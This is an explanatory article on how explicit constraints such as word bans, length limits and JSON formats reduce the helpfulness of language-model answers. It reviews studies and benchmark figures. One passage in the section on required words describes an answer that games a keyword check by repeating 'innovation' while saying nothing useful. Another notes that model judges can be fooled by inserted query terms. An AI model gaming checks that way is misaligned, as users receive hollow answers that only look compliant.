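# The trade-off between satisfying explicit constraints and giving a helpful answer in language models

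## What explicit constraints are and how their cost to an answer is defined

Many requests to a language model, called prompts, contain both a task and rules about the form of the reply. Each such rule is an explicit constraint. A length rule might limit a product description to 50 words. A format rule might require the ingredients of a recipe as JSON, a notation that software can read as named fields. A keyword rule might forbid the word "surprise" in a party invitation. A model can obey any of these rules and still give a worse answer than it would have given without the rule. For example, the product description might omit the one detail buyers need, or the invitation might shrink to two flat sentences. The trade-off between constraints and helpfulness concerns how large such losses are and whether they are avoidable.

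A short program can verify all three rules without judging the content, by counting the words, trying to read the JSON, or searching for the forbidden word. Researchers call such constraints verifiable. A request for a funny tone is also a constraint, but no simple program can determine whether a reply is funny. *MulDimIF* (2025), a framework for testing how well models follow instructions, sorts constraints into four categories, which cover content (keywords, punctuation), format, length and the language of the reply.

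### Why people set such rules

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, surveyed 51 professionals, most of them software engineers, at a large technology company in autumn 2023. The respondents described 134 cases where they needed or wanted to constrain a model's output. The table gives the main kinds of constraint, with the precision most respondents expected. Some cases fall under several kinds.

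| Kind of rule | Share of the 134 cases | Expected match |
|---|---|---|
| A standard or custom format or template | 26.1% | exact |
| One option from a fixed list | 23.9% | exact |
| Valid JSON | 16.4% | exact |
| A target length | 16.4% | approximate |
| Leaving out certain terms, items or actions | 8.2% | exact |
| A style, tone or persona | 6.7% | approximate |
| Including or repeating certain terms | 2.2% | exact |

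Most of the format rules exist because another program reads the output. A respondent who has a model sort film reviews into positive and negative wants only a label such as "Positive", because an explanation after it can break the code that reads the label. Length rules often come from physical or technical limits on space. A YouTube Shorts title, for example, can have at most 100 characters, and respondents reported that text too long for its space on the screen usually gets "thrown away". Other respondents had to match a house style, such as a guide for news summaries that favors the active voice.

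How much a broken rule matters depends on who or what receives the answer. *Scriptorium* (2026) describes a search platform for digital libraries in which seven AI agents assist users. The developers wrote a length limit into every agent's prompt, and for five agents they rely on the model to respect it. The other two produce search suggestions that appear as clickable buttons. A reader forgives a summary that runs slightly over, but malformed text would break the buttons, so ordinary code also cuts each suggestion to seven words.

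### How often real requests carry them

Liu and colleagues asked professionals for cases where a constraint would help, so their percentages show which constraints those professionals want but don't measure how many requests contain one. They also warn that one company's staff may not resemble the industry, let alone casual users.

For software, the text of the prompts is better evidence. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) analysed 2,163 prompt templates (fixed prompts with slots for the user's input) from open-source applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. They divided the text into seven kinds of component. Output format and constraints were among the four most common, along with the task and its context. A language model labelled the components, and human checkers confirmed 86% of its labels on average. It is uncertain whether commercial products look the same,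 because GitHub leaves out enterprise and closed-source projects, as Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) point out in *Prompts in the Wild*, a study of 57,640 prompts from the site.

Ordinary users set constraints as well. For *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) took the first message of each conversation in a large public collection from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models. They removed messages that were toxic, about code or not in English. A language model then estimated whether each remaining message set constraints, using a definition from *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024), which had filtered real requests in a similar way. Lior and colleagues kept the tenth of the messages that the model was most certain about, and another model split each one into its separate constraints. The resulting dataset has 7,523 tasks and 24,731 distinct constraints,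 with an average of 3.25 per task. One user, for example, wanted a 16-line poem about a puppy who is nervous about adoption, with a mention of his black spots and at least two lines of dialogue from his new family.

The tenth is a cut-off that the researchers chose, so the dataset can't be used to estimate what share of all chat requests contains a constraint, but it does show what constrained requests look like. The most common rules concern content: what to include, avoid or emphasise. A simple program can't check many of these. It could roughly check "mention the puppy's black spots" by searching for keywords, but not "focus on the economic impact". Findings about checkable constraints therefore cover only part of what people ask for, though apparently a difficult part. The 14 models that Lior and colleagues tested had the most consistent trouble with length rules, especially exact counts,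 followed by format rules.

Because so many of the constraints require judgement, Lior and colleagues used a language model to grade the replies. This judge received the task, the reply and one constraint, and answered yes or no to whether the reply met the constraint. An obvious weakness is that the judge, DeepSeek-V3, was also one of the 14 models tested and scored highest. However, three other judges also ranked it first on a sample of 500 tasks.

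### Checking compliance by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way of checking compliance without a judge. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including word, sentence and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, JSON output, a fixed number of bullet points, all capitals, no commas, and a set closing phrase. A small program checks each type of constraint and returns "followed" or "not followed".

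To build the prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task. Random choice sometimes produces contradictory prompts, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical ones. They then had a model rephrase the rest for variety and edited the results by hand. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which reuses the design, reports that 56.4% of the prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three.

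IFEval reports the compliance rate in two ways. The rate per constraint is the share of all constraints that the model satisfied. The rate per prompt is the share of prompts on which it satisfied every one. For a single prompt with n constraints, let f₁ to fₙ be 1 where the model followed the rule and 0 where it did not:

share of constraints satisfied = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

all constraints satisfied = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

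One failure makes the product zero, so the rate per prompt drops quickly as the number of rules grows. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, follows all the rules in a three-rule prompt only 73% of the time.

Both rates come in a strict and a loose version. Suppose the rule is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model sets that sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold type break the exact match, so the strict check fails the reply, which seems unfair. The loose check also tests versions of the reply with the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these removed. It accepts the reply if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. But a reply that is too long may then pass because its first line was removed, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement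 to the strict one.

| Model and date of the replies | Per constraint, strict | Per constraint, loose | Per prompt, strict | Per prompt, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 83.57% | 85.37% | 76.89% | 79.30% |
| PaLM 2 S, August 2023 | 55.76% | 59.11% | 43.07% | 46.95% |

These models are long out of date, and their figures are now useful mainly for showing that the choice between counting constraints and counting prompts changes a score far more than the choice between strict and loose scoring. Terms also vary between papers. Lior and colleagues use "strict" for the all-or-nothing score on a prompt, which is unrelated to how asterisks are treated.

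IFEval does not score content. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a reply with the wrong builder, city and century would pass. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) also separate compliance from accuracy, since a model can be accurate without following the rules, or the reverse. They object that some of IFEval's rules, such as a set number of words in capitals, are easy to measure but rarely useful in practice. More useful rules could make a compliance rate a better predictor of behaviour in real applications, but it still would not measure how good the compliant answers are.

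### Necessary and avoidable cost

The shopkeeper's 50-word limit has a reason, perhaps the size of a shelf label, so 50 good words are more helpful than 300 excellent ones that do not fit. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes output constraints as something a user adds "to craft a more useful answer". In this sense, following a constraint is part of being helpful, and the answer a model gives without the constraint is a reference point for measurement rather than an ideal.

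Measuring the rule's cost still requires scoring content separately from form. Otherwise the 300-word description would count as useless, and there would be nothing to compare. Let U be the usefulness of an answer in a narrower sense, meaning how correct, complete and relevant its content is for the purpose of the request, whether or not it obeys the rules of form. Two costs follow from this definition, and the terms for them are coined here.

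Necessary cost = best U over all answers − best U over compliant answers

Avoidable cost = best U over compliant answers − U of the model's compliant answer

Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a broken boiler and wants the answer in 50 words. The best possible answer of any length deserves 9 out of 10, and the best possible answer in 50 words deserves 8, because a useful remark about the landlord's duties doesn't fit. The model's own 50-word answer deserves 5. The necessary cost, which comes from the limit itself, is 9 − 8 = 1, and the avoidable cost is 8 − 5 = 3.

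The necessary cost cannot be negative, because the compliant answers are a subset of all answers, and the best answer in a subset cannot be better than the best answer overall. It depends only on the task and the rule, so a better model does not reduce it. The avoidable cost depends on the model and on how people use it, and better training or a better procedure could in principle bring it to zero. The two costs alone are not enough to decide whether to set the rule, since the tenant may gladly give up a point for an answer that fits in a text message.

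The definitions don't give an avoidable cost for an answer that breaks the rule. Measuring that cost would require a joint score for compliance and usefulness. The definitions fail altogether when the set of rules is infeasible, meaning that no possible answer satisfies all of them.

### How researchers estimate the costs

Researchers judge a model's replies to the same task with and without the constraint side by side, because they cannot observe the best possible answer or the best one that satisfies the constraint. In this paired comparison, the task and the model stay the same, so a consistent difference between the replies suggests that the constraint caused it.

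The difference is not the sum of the two costs. If the model's free answer about the boiler scores 7 and its constrained answer scores 5, the observed drop is 2, although the constrained answer is 4 points short of the best. The drop can even be negative, because a rule sometimes leads a model to a better answer than it would usually give.

The measured loss of quality also depends on whether the judge sees answers singly or in pairs. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added small rules of wording, such as a ban on commas, to 40 prompts. A model judge found an average quality drop of 3.5% when it scored each answer on its own, but 23% when it saw both answers to a prompt together, with the same model writing the answers. A likely explanation is that a short, competent answer seems adequate until the judge can compare it with a fuller one. But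 a judge that sees a pair might also favour the longer text. To test this, the researchers had ten people with scientific or technical training rate 960 pairs without knowing which answer was constrained. The raters found larger losses in coverage and helpfulness than in readability and concision, which supports the view that the constrained answers had lost content. Scores for single answers are therefore weak evidence that a constraint does not reduce quality.

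Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning helps to locate the source of a loss. Developers first produce a base model, which only continues a given text. Instruction tuning then turns it into a model that answers requests, by training it on examples of requests with good replies and often afterwards on people's preferences between replies. If a rule damages the tuned model's answers but leaves the base model's about as good as before, the rule alone is unlikely to be the cause, and the tuning probably contributes.

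The most practical stand-in for the best compliant answer is two-pass generation, in which the model first answers freely and then rewrites its answer to satisfy the constraint. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried this on ten prompts with a ban on commas or on the word "the". Llama-3.1-8B's answers were 49% as long as its free answers when the original prompt included the ban, and 96% as long when it rewrote a free answer. For Mistral-7B the figures were 52% and 91%, and for Qwen-2.5-7B 13% and 59%. Length is only a rough proxy for usefulness, and the rewriting prompt also told the models to stay comprehensive, so part of the recovery may come from that request. Still, the longer rewrites make it hard to argue that the bans themselves forced the single-pass answers to be so short.

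Two-pass generation gives a lower bound on the avoidable cost, because the best compliant answer is at least as good as any rewritten answer that follows the rule. If the rewritten boiler advice scores 7 and the one-pass advice scores 5, at least 2 points of the loss were avoidable. The best possible answer scores 9, and a second pass alone cannot show whether the other 2 points were avoidable too.

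## Banned and required words and punctuation

A ban on commas should barely reduce the quality of an answer. A writer can split a long sentence in two or join the items of a list with "and", and so should be able to explain almost any topic fully without commas. If quality drops a lot, most of that drop must be avoidable. Harmless bans are therefore a good test of how models handle constraints, which is why Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose them. They concede that nobody really wants an explanation without commas, and compare the bans to a stress test in engineering.

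### How much the bans cost

The 40 prompts in their study (April 2026) ask for explanations, practical advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, all of which call for several paragraphs. The researchers added one of eight rules to each prompt. Three rules each ban one punctuation mark (commas, colons or semicolons), one bans lists, one bans the word "the", and one bans five linking words such as "however" and "therefore". The other two ban commas together with either colons or lists. GPT-4o rated the unconstrained and constrained answers side by side, giving each a score from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, which covers depth, detail and examples.

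All seven instruction-tuned models gave less comprehensive responses. The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Pairs in which the free answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
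| OLMo-3-7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The Llama with 70 billion parameters lost more than the one with 8 billion. Two other judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the answers of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and ranked the three models in the same order. The losses also appeared on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 17.2% and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 40.5% under three of the bans. Llama lost nothing on the mathematics questions, which it answers briefly even without a ban.

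The researchers illustrate the effect with a request to explain gradient descent, a method for training neural networks. Without constraints, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a clearly structured answer of 685 tokens (words or pieces of words). When it was banned from using commas, it wrote 297 tokens of plain prose. An appendix gives the same two numbers as the model's average lengths, so it is unclear whether they describe this example or all the answers.

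Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B followed most of the bans in over 90% of their answers. The main exception was the colon ban, which Llama followed in 66% of its answers because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:".

The size of the loss depended heavily on the ban.

| Ban | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −23.5% | −31.0% | −42.1% | −71.0% |
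| Colons | −17.0% | −28.3% | −30.4% | −44.3% |
| Semicolons | −12.8% | −25.6% | −32.6% | −41.5% |
| Lists | −2.8% | −16.8% | −15.4% | −18.4% |
| "The" | −20.4% | −24.2% | −32.0% | −50.7% |
| Five linking words | −16.0% | −22.5% | −27.2% | −36.5% |
| Commas and colons | −35.1% | −31.7% | −41.2% | −71.1% |
| Commas and lists | −10.9% | −26.6% | −26.7% | −51.0% |

These figures suggest that much of the loss was avoidable. GPT-4o-mini lost about a third of its comprehensiveness under the semicolon ban, although a full stop can replace almost any semicolon. The double ban on commas and lists provides stronger evidence, because all four models lost less under it than under the comma ban alone. Every answer that obeys the double ban also obeys the comma ban, so the models could have done at least as well under the comma ban. The difference may be due to wording, because the double ban also included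 an instruction to write "only in flowing prose paragraphs", and so described what to write as well as what to avoid.

### Whether the shorter answers lost content

The main evidence that GPT-4o was not simply favoring longer answers is a set of 960 pairs rated by ten people. Their ratings of Llama-3.1-8B's answers fell by 27% for both comprehensiveness and helpfulness, but by only 15% for both readability and concision. For Mistral-7B, ratings fell by 17% for both comprehensiveness and helpfulness, 9% for readability and 6% for concision. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that a mere preference for length would have lowered all the ratings about equally.

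The human ratings also have weaknesses. The constrained answers were usually much shorter, yet raters found them less concise, probably because the instructions described a short answer with little in it as "empty, not concise". Ratings for correctness also fell, by 11% for Llama and 22% for Qwen-2.5-7B, although leaving out a fact does not make the rest of an answer wrong. Perhaps the raters disliked answers with less content and marked them down on everything. They weren't told which answer was constrained, but they could easily have noticed that a word as common as "the" was missing.

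The researchers also answered the objection about length by counting facts. For eight of the prompts, GPT-4o listed the separate factual claims in each free answer, usually between 11 and 20, and then checked whether the constrained answer conveyed each one in any wording. On average across three models, the constrained answers conveyed only 49.8% of the claims. Padding cannot raise this percentage, because only the listed claims count.

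But the count covers only claims that appear in the free answer, so a constrained answer gets no credit for a good point that the free answer lacked. It also has no control. The models choose their words partly at random, so two free answers to the same question would differ as well, and the researchers did not measure how many claims those two would share.

Their own figures suggest that the number would be far below 100%. Without lists, Mistral-7B's answers were slightly longer than its free answers, and GPT-4o rated them only 2.8% less comprehensive across all 40 prompts. Yet they contained just 59.2% of the free answers' claims. Under the comma ban, Mistral's answers were only 39% as long as its free answers but still contained 49.9% of their claims. Much of the missing half is therefore probably ordinary variation between answers, and the claim count doesn't show that banning commas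 halves what a model tells the user. The side-by-side ratings are better evidence that content was lost.

### Why the answers shrink

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the effect a planning failure. In their account, instruction tuning teaches a model a few templates for good answers, such as a bold title followed by numbered steps with explanations. When a ban blocks tokens the template requires, the model has no other plan for a thorough answer and writes a minimal one. They tested this account in several ways.

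In most cases, the short answers probably don't reflect an inability to write a long answer that obeys the ban. Two-pass generation restored answers to between 59% and 96% of their free length, depending on the model. When asked how vaccines work without using "the", Qwen-2.5-7B wrote 55 words in one pass. Its free answer had 402 words in seven steps, and its rewrite of that answer had 323 words and kept all seven steps. The comma ban was harder for Qwen. Its rewrites reached only 40% of the free length, which suggests that it does struggle to write at length without commas.

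However, nobody rated the rewrites for quality. Only the rewriting prompt included a request for a comprehensive answer. Adding that request to the one-pass prompt would show how much of the recovery comes from the request and how much from the second pass.

The rarity of comma-free essays doesn't explain why Llama wrote short answers when commas were banned. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so a long answer without commas might be too unlikely for it to produce. The researchers tested this by using the base version of each model to measure perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. Llama's free answers had a perplexity of 1.8, its long rewrites 2.0 and its short one-pass answers 2.5, so the short answers were less probable than the long ones. The result is less clear for the other two models. Mistral's rewrites had a higher perplexity than its one-pass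 answers (2.8 against 2.2), and both kinds of constrained answer from Qwen had a perplexity above 5, compared with 2.0 for its free answers.

**Does the model settle on a short answer before it starts writing?** As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, in each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from these numbers. The researchers took each of the 40 prompts in three versions (free, without commas and without "the") and tried to predict the length of the answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They scored the predictions with R²:

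R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average length)

The probes' length predictions are scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average length. The best probes scored 0.51 for Mistral-7B, 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.93 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.85 and 0.94 for two other models. The researchers conclude that the model's strategy is set before it generates the first token.

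This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe's data mixed prompts with and without bans. Suppose a model's free answers all have about 400 words and its constrained answers about 50. A probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a ban would predict the length almost perfectly, even if the model had planned nothing. It would also do best on the models whose answers shrink the most, which is the pattern the researchers found and took as support. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe already reached 0.77 at the earliest layer tested, where the model has done little processing. A fairer test would predict length among the constrained answers alone.

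The comparison with base models tests whether any language model would react this way. Under the same eight bans, comprehensiveness fell by 8% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 11% for that of Mistral-7B, and rose by 7% for that of Qwen-2.5-7B. The answer written without the ban won between 45% and 59% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. A ban therefore doesn't necessarily ruin an answer. The tuned version of Qwen lost 48%, and its difference from the base version is hard to explain without the tuning.

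The case is weaker for the other two. Mistral lost 11% before tuning and 17% after. When "the" was banned, the base versions of Llama and Mistral lost 23% and 24%, about as much as the tuned versions. The researchers do not report how often the base models obeyed, and a ban that a model ignores should not make its answer worse. The base models' answers without a ban scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall.

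*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) independently supports the idea that tuning narrows a model's style. It compared 17 models on 24 features of language and found less variety in the instruction-tuned ones. But the template account does not easily explain the differences between bans. Lists are central to the template, yet banning them did the least damage, less even than banning semicolons, which are hardly part of it. A simpler possibility is that the models treat an added restriction as a sign that the user wants a short, plain answer. This would also fit the success of the second pass, where the model already has a long answer to work from. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

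### Rules that companies actually use

Many companies tell a chatbot to sound professional or skip the pleasantries, though few ban commas. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested four of these more common rules on two models, again using GPT-4o to compare the answers in pairs.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a strictly professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No greeting or opener such as "Certainly!" | −17.6% | −40.4% |
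| Use cautious words such as "may" and "might" | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use plain language without jargon | −33.1% | −50.1% |

Part of the loss from requiring plain language is intended, since a reader who asks for simple words and short sentences expects less technical detail. More surprisingly, Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 under the rule against openers, even though that rule restricts only the first few words.

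The researchers think an opener such as "Certainly!" triggers the template for a full answer, so a model that can't use the opener doesn't follow the template. Their own example counts against this, because Qwen's unconstrained answer about vaccines begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", with no pleasantry to remove. The rule also required the model to start "directly with the first substantive sentence", which may have led to a shorter answer. Developers could check this easily by deleting the opener with ordinary code, as *Scriptorium*'s developers do with overlong search suggestions, and comparing the results.

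How far these findings apply to current systems is uncertain. The two-pass and base-model tests cover three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the probes add only two more, the larger with 30 billion. The only closed model tested, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a replication on 2026 frontier models. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports losses in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its tests added keyword rules together with four other kinds of constraint, so the main results don't isolate the effect of a banned word.

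### Bans that software enforces

A developer can also enforce a ban through constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the rule as the model writes, so the model has to continue with another. This method might do less harm than a ban in the prompt if part of the harm comes from how models react to the prompt.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma-3-4B and gpt-oss-20B, on the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain forbidden words and someone else guesses it. The models wrote clues for Italian cards. People guessed the answer from 23.4% of the clues when the prompt listed the forbidden words, and from 38.1% when software blocked those words during generation. The researchers suspect that listing the words makes a model overly cautious, so it says too little, while blocking them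 forces it to find a precise paraphrase. But the percentages apparently correspond to 15 correct guesses out of 64 and 24 out of 63, so the gap could be due to chance.

Taboo's ban necessarily makes clues less helpful, because the forbidden words are the most useful ones for a clue. But when people wrote clues under the same rules, others still guessed 85% of the words, so good clues are possible within the rules and most of the models' shortfall was avoidable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote clues, but for only ten cards and only with the ban in place, so their results don't show how much the ban hurt their clues.

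*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that telling a model not to use a word sometimes makes the model more likely to use it. This failure of compliance gives developers another reason to consider enforcing a ban in software.

The effect of banning words on the quality of a text depends on how the software blocks them. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) banned Gemma-3-12B from using up to 8,000 overused words and phrases in stories, such as the name "Elara", which the model used about 85,000 times as often as human writers. Their program lets the model write until a banned phrase appears, then returns to the start of the phrase, makes its first token much less likely and lets the model continue. GPT-5, used as the judge, rated these stories slightly higher than the unrestricted ones. Another program blocks the first token of each banned phrase everywhere. To stop "catatonic",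 for example, it might block the token "cat" and so every other word that starts with it. With 8,000 banned patterns, this method lowered the quality of the stories to 28 out of 100 and produced misspellings and incoherent passages.

The better result comes from a favourable case. The banned phrases were clichés, so removing them may in itself improve a story, and a character can have many names other than Elara. The method also reduced generation speed by 69% to 96% because it went back so often. Still, a model can avoid thousands of phrases without writing worse, so the large losses from banning only the semicolon seem even less necessary.

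### Required words

A model may force a required word into a sentence where it doesn't belong. If a shop owner wants "handmade" in every product description, the word will make sense for a vase but may sound strange for a phone charger.

Compliance checks cannot detect whether an answer is helpful. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024), for instance, measures success only by whether the required words appear. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the example of a request for a company description in under 50 words that uses "innovation" at least three times. One answer passes the keyword check by repeating "innovation" over and over, and adds that the company's products break and its customers leave. The example does not show how often models write such text.

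Measurements of the harm come mostly from methods that steer the model towards a required word during generation. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains that this is harder than blocking a word because the software often has to search for a likely text that contains it. *COLD Decoding* (2022), one such method, included more of the required words than a specialised rival, but its text was slightly less fluent. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) compares generated texts with reference sentences that use each keyword meaningfully. Some of the methods that inserted the keyword most often used it less relevantly, producing texts that resembled the references less.

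Translation gives a more practical test, because clients often require particular terms. The system in *It Takes Two* (2025) translates from English into German, Spanish and Russian. Its translations overlapped most with the reference translations when it had to use the proper technical terms. When it had to use randomly chosen terms, it included about 98% of them, but the overlap was lower. Its developers interpret this as a poorer fit with the context. Overlap is an imperfect measure here, because a required term raises the score whenever the reference contains it. In *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), which uses a different quality score, two 4-billion-parameter models did slightly better with no required terms. The differences are small, probably because even the random terms came from the text to be translated and so usually fit naturally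 in the translation.

A model judge may also overlook a badly placed keyword. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) inserted the words of a search query into unrelated passages. In most of the tests, GPT-4 rated these passages as marginally relevant instead of irrelevant. A judge with the same weakness would underestimate the harm from forced keywords.

None of these works compares the usefulness of a current chat model's answers to the same request with and without a required word. The loss of usefulness from required words is therefore much less certain than the loss from banned ones. It probably depends on how well the word fits the subject. Advice about a broken boiler will contain "boiler" anyway, but having to include "innovation" can only make it less useful.

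## Required output formats such as JSON

A required format should harm an answer even less than a ban on commas. A JSON field can hold text of any length, so a recipe site could put a model's best unconstrained answer in a field called "recipe" and lose nothing. The format therefore doesn't have to make the answer noticeably worse, unless it leaves no room for something the user needs, such as an explanation. Yet some studies find that models solve fewer problems and write worse when they have to use a format, while others find almost no difference.

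Most of these studies give the model a schema, which describes the fields an answer must have. A common schema has one field for the reasoning and one for the final answer. Besides JSON, researchers have tested XML (puts each field between a pair of tags), YAML (puts each field on its own line), Markdown (marks headings and lists with symbols such as # and *) and LaTeX (a language for typesetting documents).

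### An early result and the objections to it

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free and formatted answers from five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. Three of their tests required reasoning: solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names, and working out where objects end up after a series of swaps. The models wrote freely, followed an instruction to use a format, wrote in JSON mode (a setting in which the provider's software ensures valid JSON), or answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format.

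Accuracy on the reasoning tests generally fell as the format restrictions became stricter, and was usually lowest in JSON mode. Converting a free-text answer to the required format afterwards barely reduced accuracy. On four classification tests, where the model only had to choose a label, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. Tam and colleagues suspect that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes in such tasks.

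Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In the last-letter test, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes from start to end, so it gave its answer before it began to reason.

Kurt wrote a critical reply, *Say What You Mean*. He has a commercial interest in the question because he works for .txt, the company behind the constrained decoding library Outlines, but his objections are specific: the free and formatted prompts differed in more than the format, and one JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter test told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming the fields.

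Kurt also objected to Tam and colleagues' use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each response. On one set of Llama-3-8B's free-form answers, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a more flexible pattern. The extraction method can therefore change a score more than the output format does.

With better prompts, Llama-3-8B did slightly better under constrained decoding on all three tests. It scored 78% instead of 77% on GSM8K, 77% instead of 73% on last letters, and 44% instead of 41% on the swaps. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so the gain there is six answers.

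These results don't show that asking for JSON is harmless, because in two of the three tests Kurt's "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON, as Castillo (2024) noticed in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. Those two tests measured the effect of enforcing the format, not requesting it. When Castillo used a plain-text prompt for the unstructured version, Llama-3-8B still did about equally well with and without JSON.

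On the swaps, GPT-4o-mini got 95.1% right in free text and 89.8% in enforced JSON. When the prompt also contained three worked examples, it got 92.7% in free text and 65.9% in enforced JSON. Poor prompts seem to explain much, but not all, of the original result.

### How constrained decoding works

Software can enforce a format by blocking tokens, just as it enforces a word ban, but the set of blocked tokens changes as the text grows. For example, almost anything can come next inside a JSON text field, but only a comma or a closing bracket can follow a finished field. The software uses a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output, to determine which tokens to allow at each point.

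Let p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) be the probability that the model gives to the token xₜ after the text so far. Let valid(xₜ) be 1 if the grammar allows that token next and 0 if it does not. Constrained decoding then picks each token with the probability

p_masked(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) × valid(xₜ)

The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

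This rule checks only the next token, which can distort the model's choice. Suppose a booking form accepts only Boston and San Diego, but the model's most likely answer is "San Francisco". The model gives "San" a probability of 60% and "Boston" 40%. After "San", it gives "Francisco" 95% and "Diego" 5%. The software allows both "San" and "Boston" because each can start a valid answer, so the model writes "San" 60% of the time. Only "Diego" is valid after that, so the form receives "San Diego" in 60% of cases, although the model gave it a probability of only 3%.

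The alternative is to choose among complete outputs, in proportion to the probability the model gives each one:

p_whole(x) ∝ p(x) × valid(x)

Here x is a whole output. The model gives "San Diego" a probability of 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% and "Boston" 40%. Among the valid outputs, these become 3/43, or 7%, and 40/43, or 93%. This reflects the model's original probabilities much better than masking does, but exact sampling is impractical for long texts because there are too many valid outputs. Researchers have developed several approximations, hoping to restore the quality that masking reduces.

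### Whether the request or the software does the damage

That hope assumes that masking causes most of the loss. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) tested this assumption by comparing free answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with constrained decoding. If the assumption were correct, most of the loss would appear only with constrained decoding.

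They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four were closed models that companies offer online. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. On the first three tasks, a correct answer counted even if it broke the format, so the scores measure reasoning rather than compliance.

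Six open models, three reasoning tests and four formats, each with and without constrained decoding, give 144 comparisons against free answers. Accuracy was significantly lower with the required format in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Significant losses were most common in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic (26 of 48). Only 6 of the 48 science comparisons showed one, but the science test has fewer questions, so a loss of the same size is harder to detect.

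The table gives each model's average change across the three tests and the available formats.

| Model | Free accuracy | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
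| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

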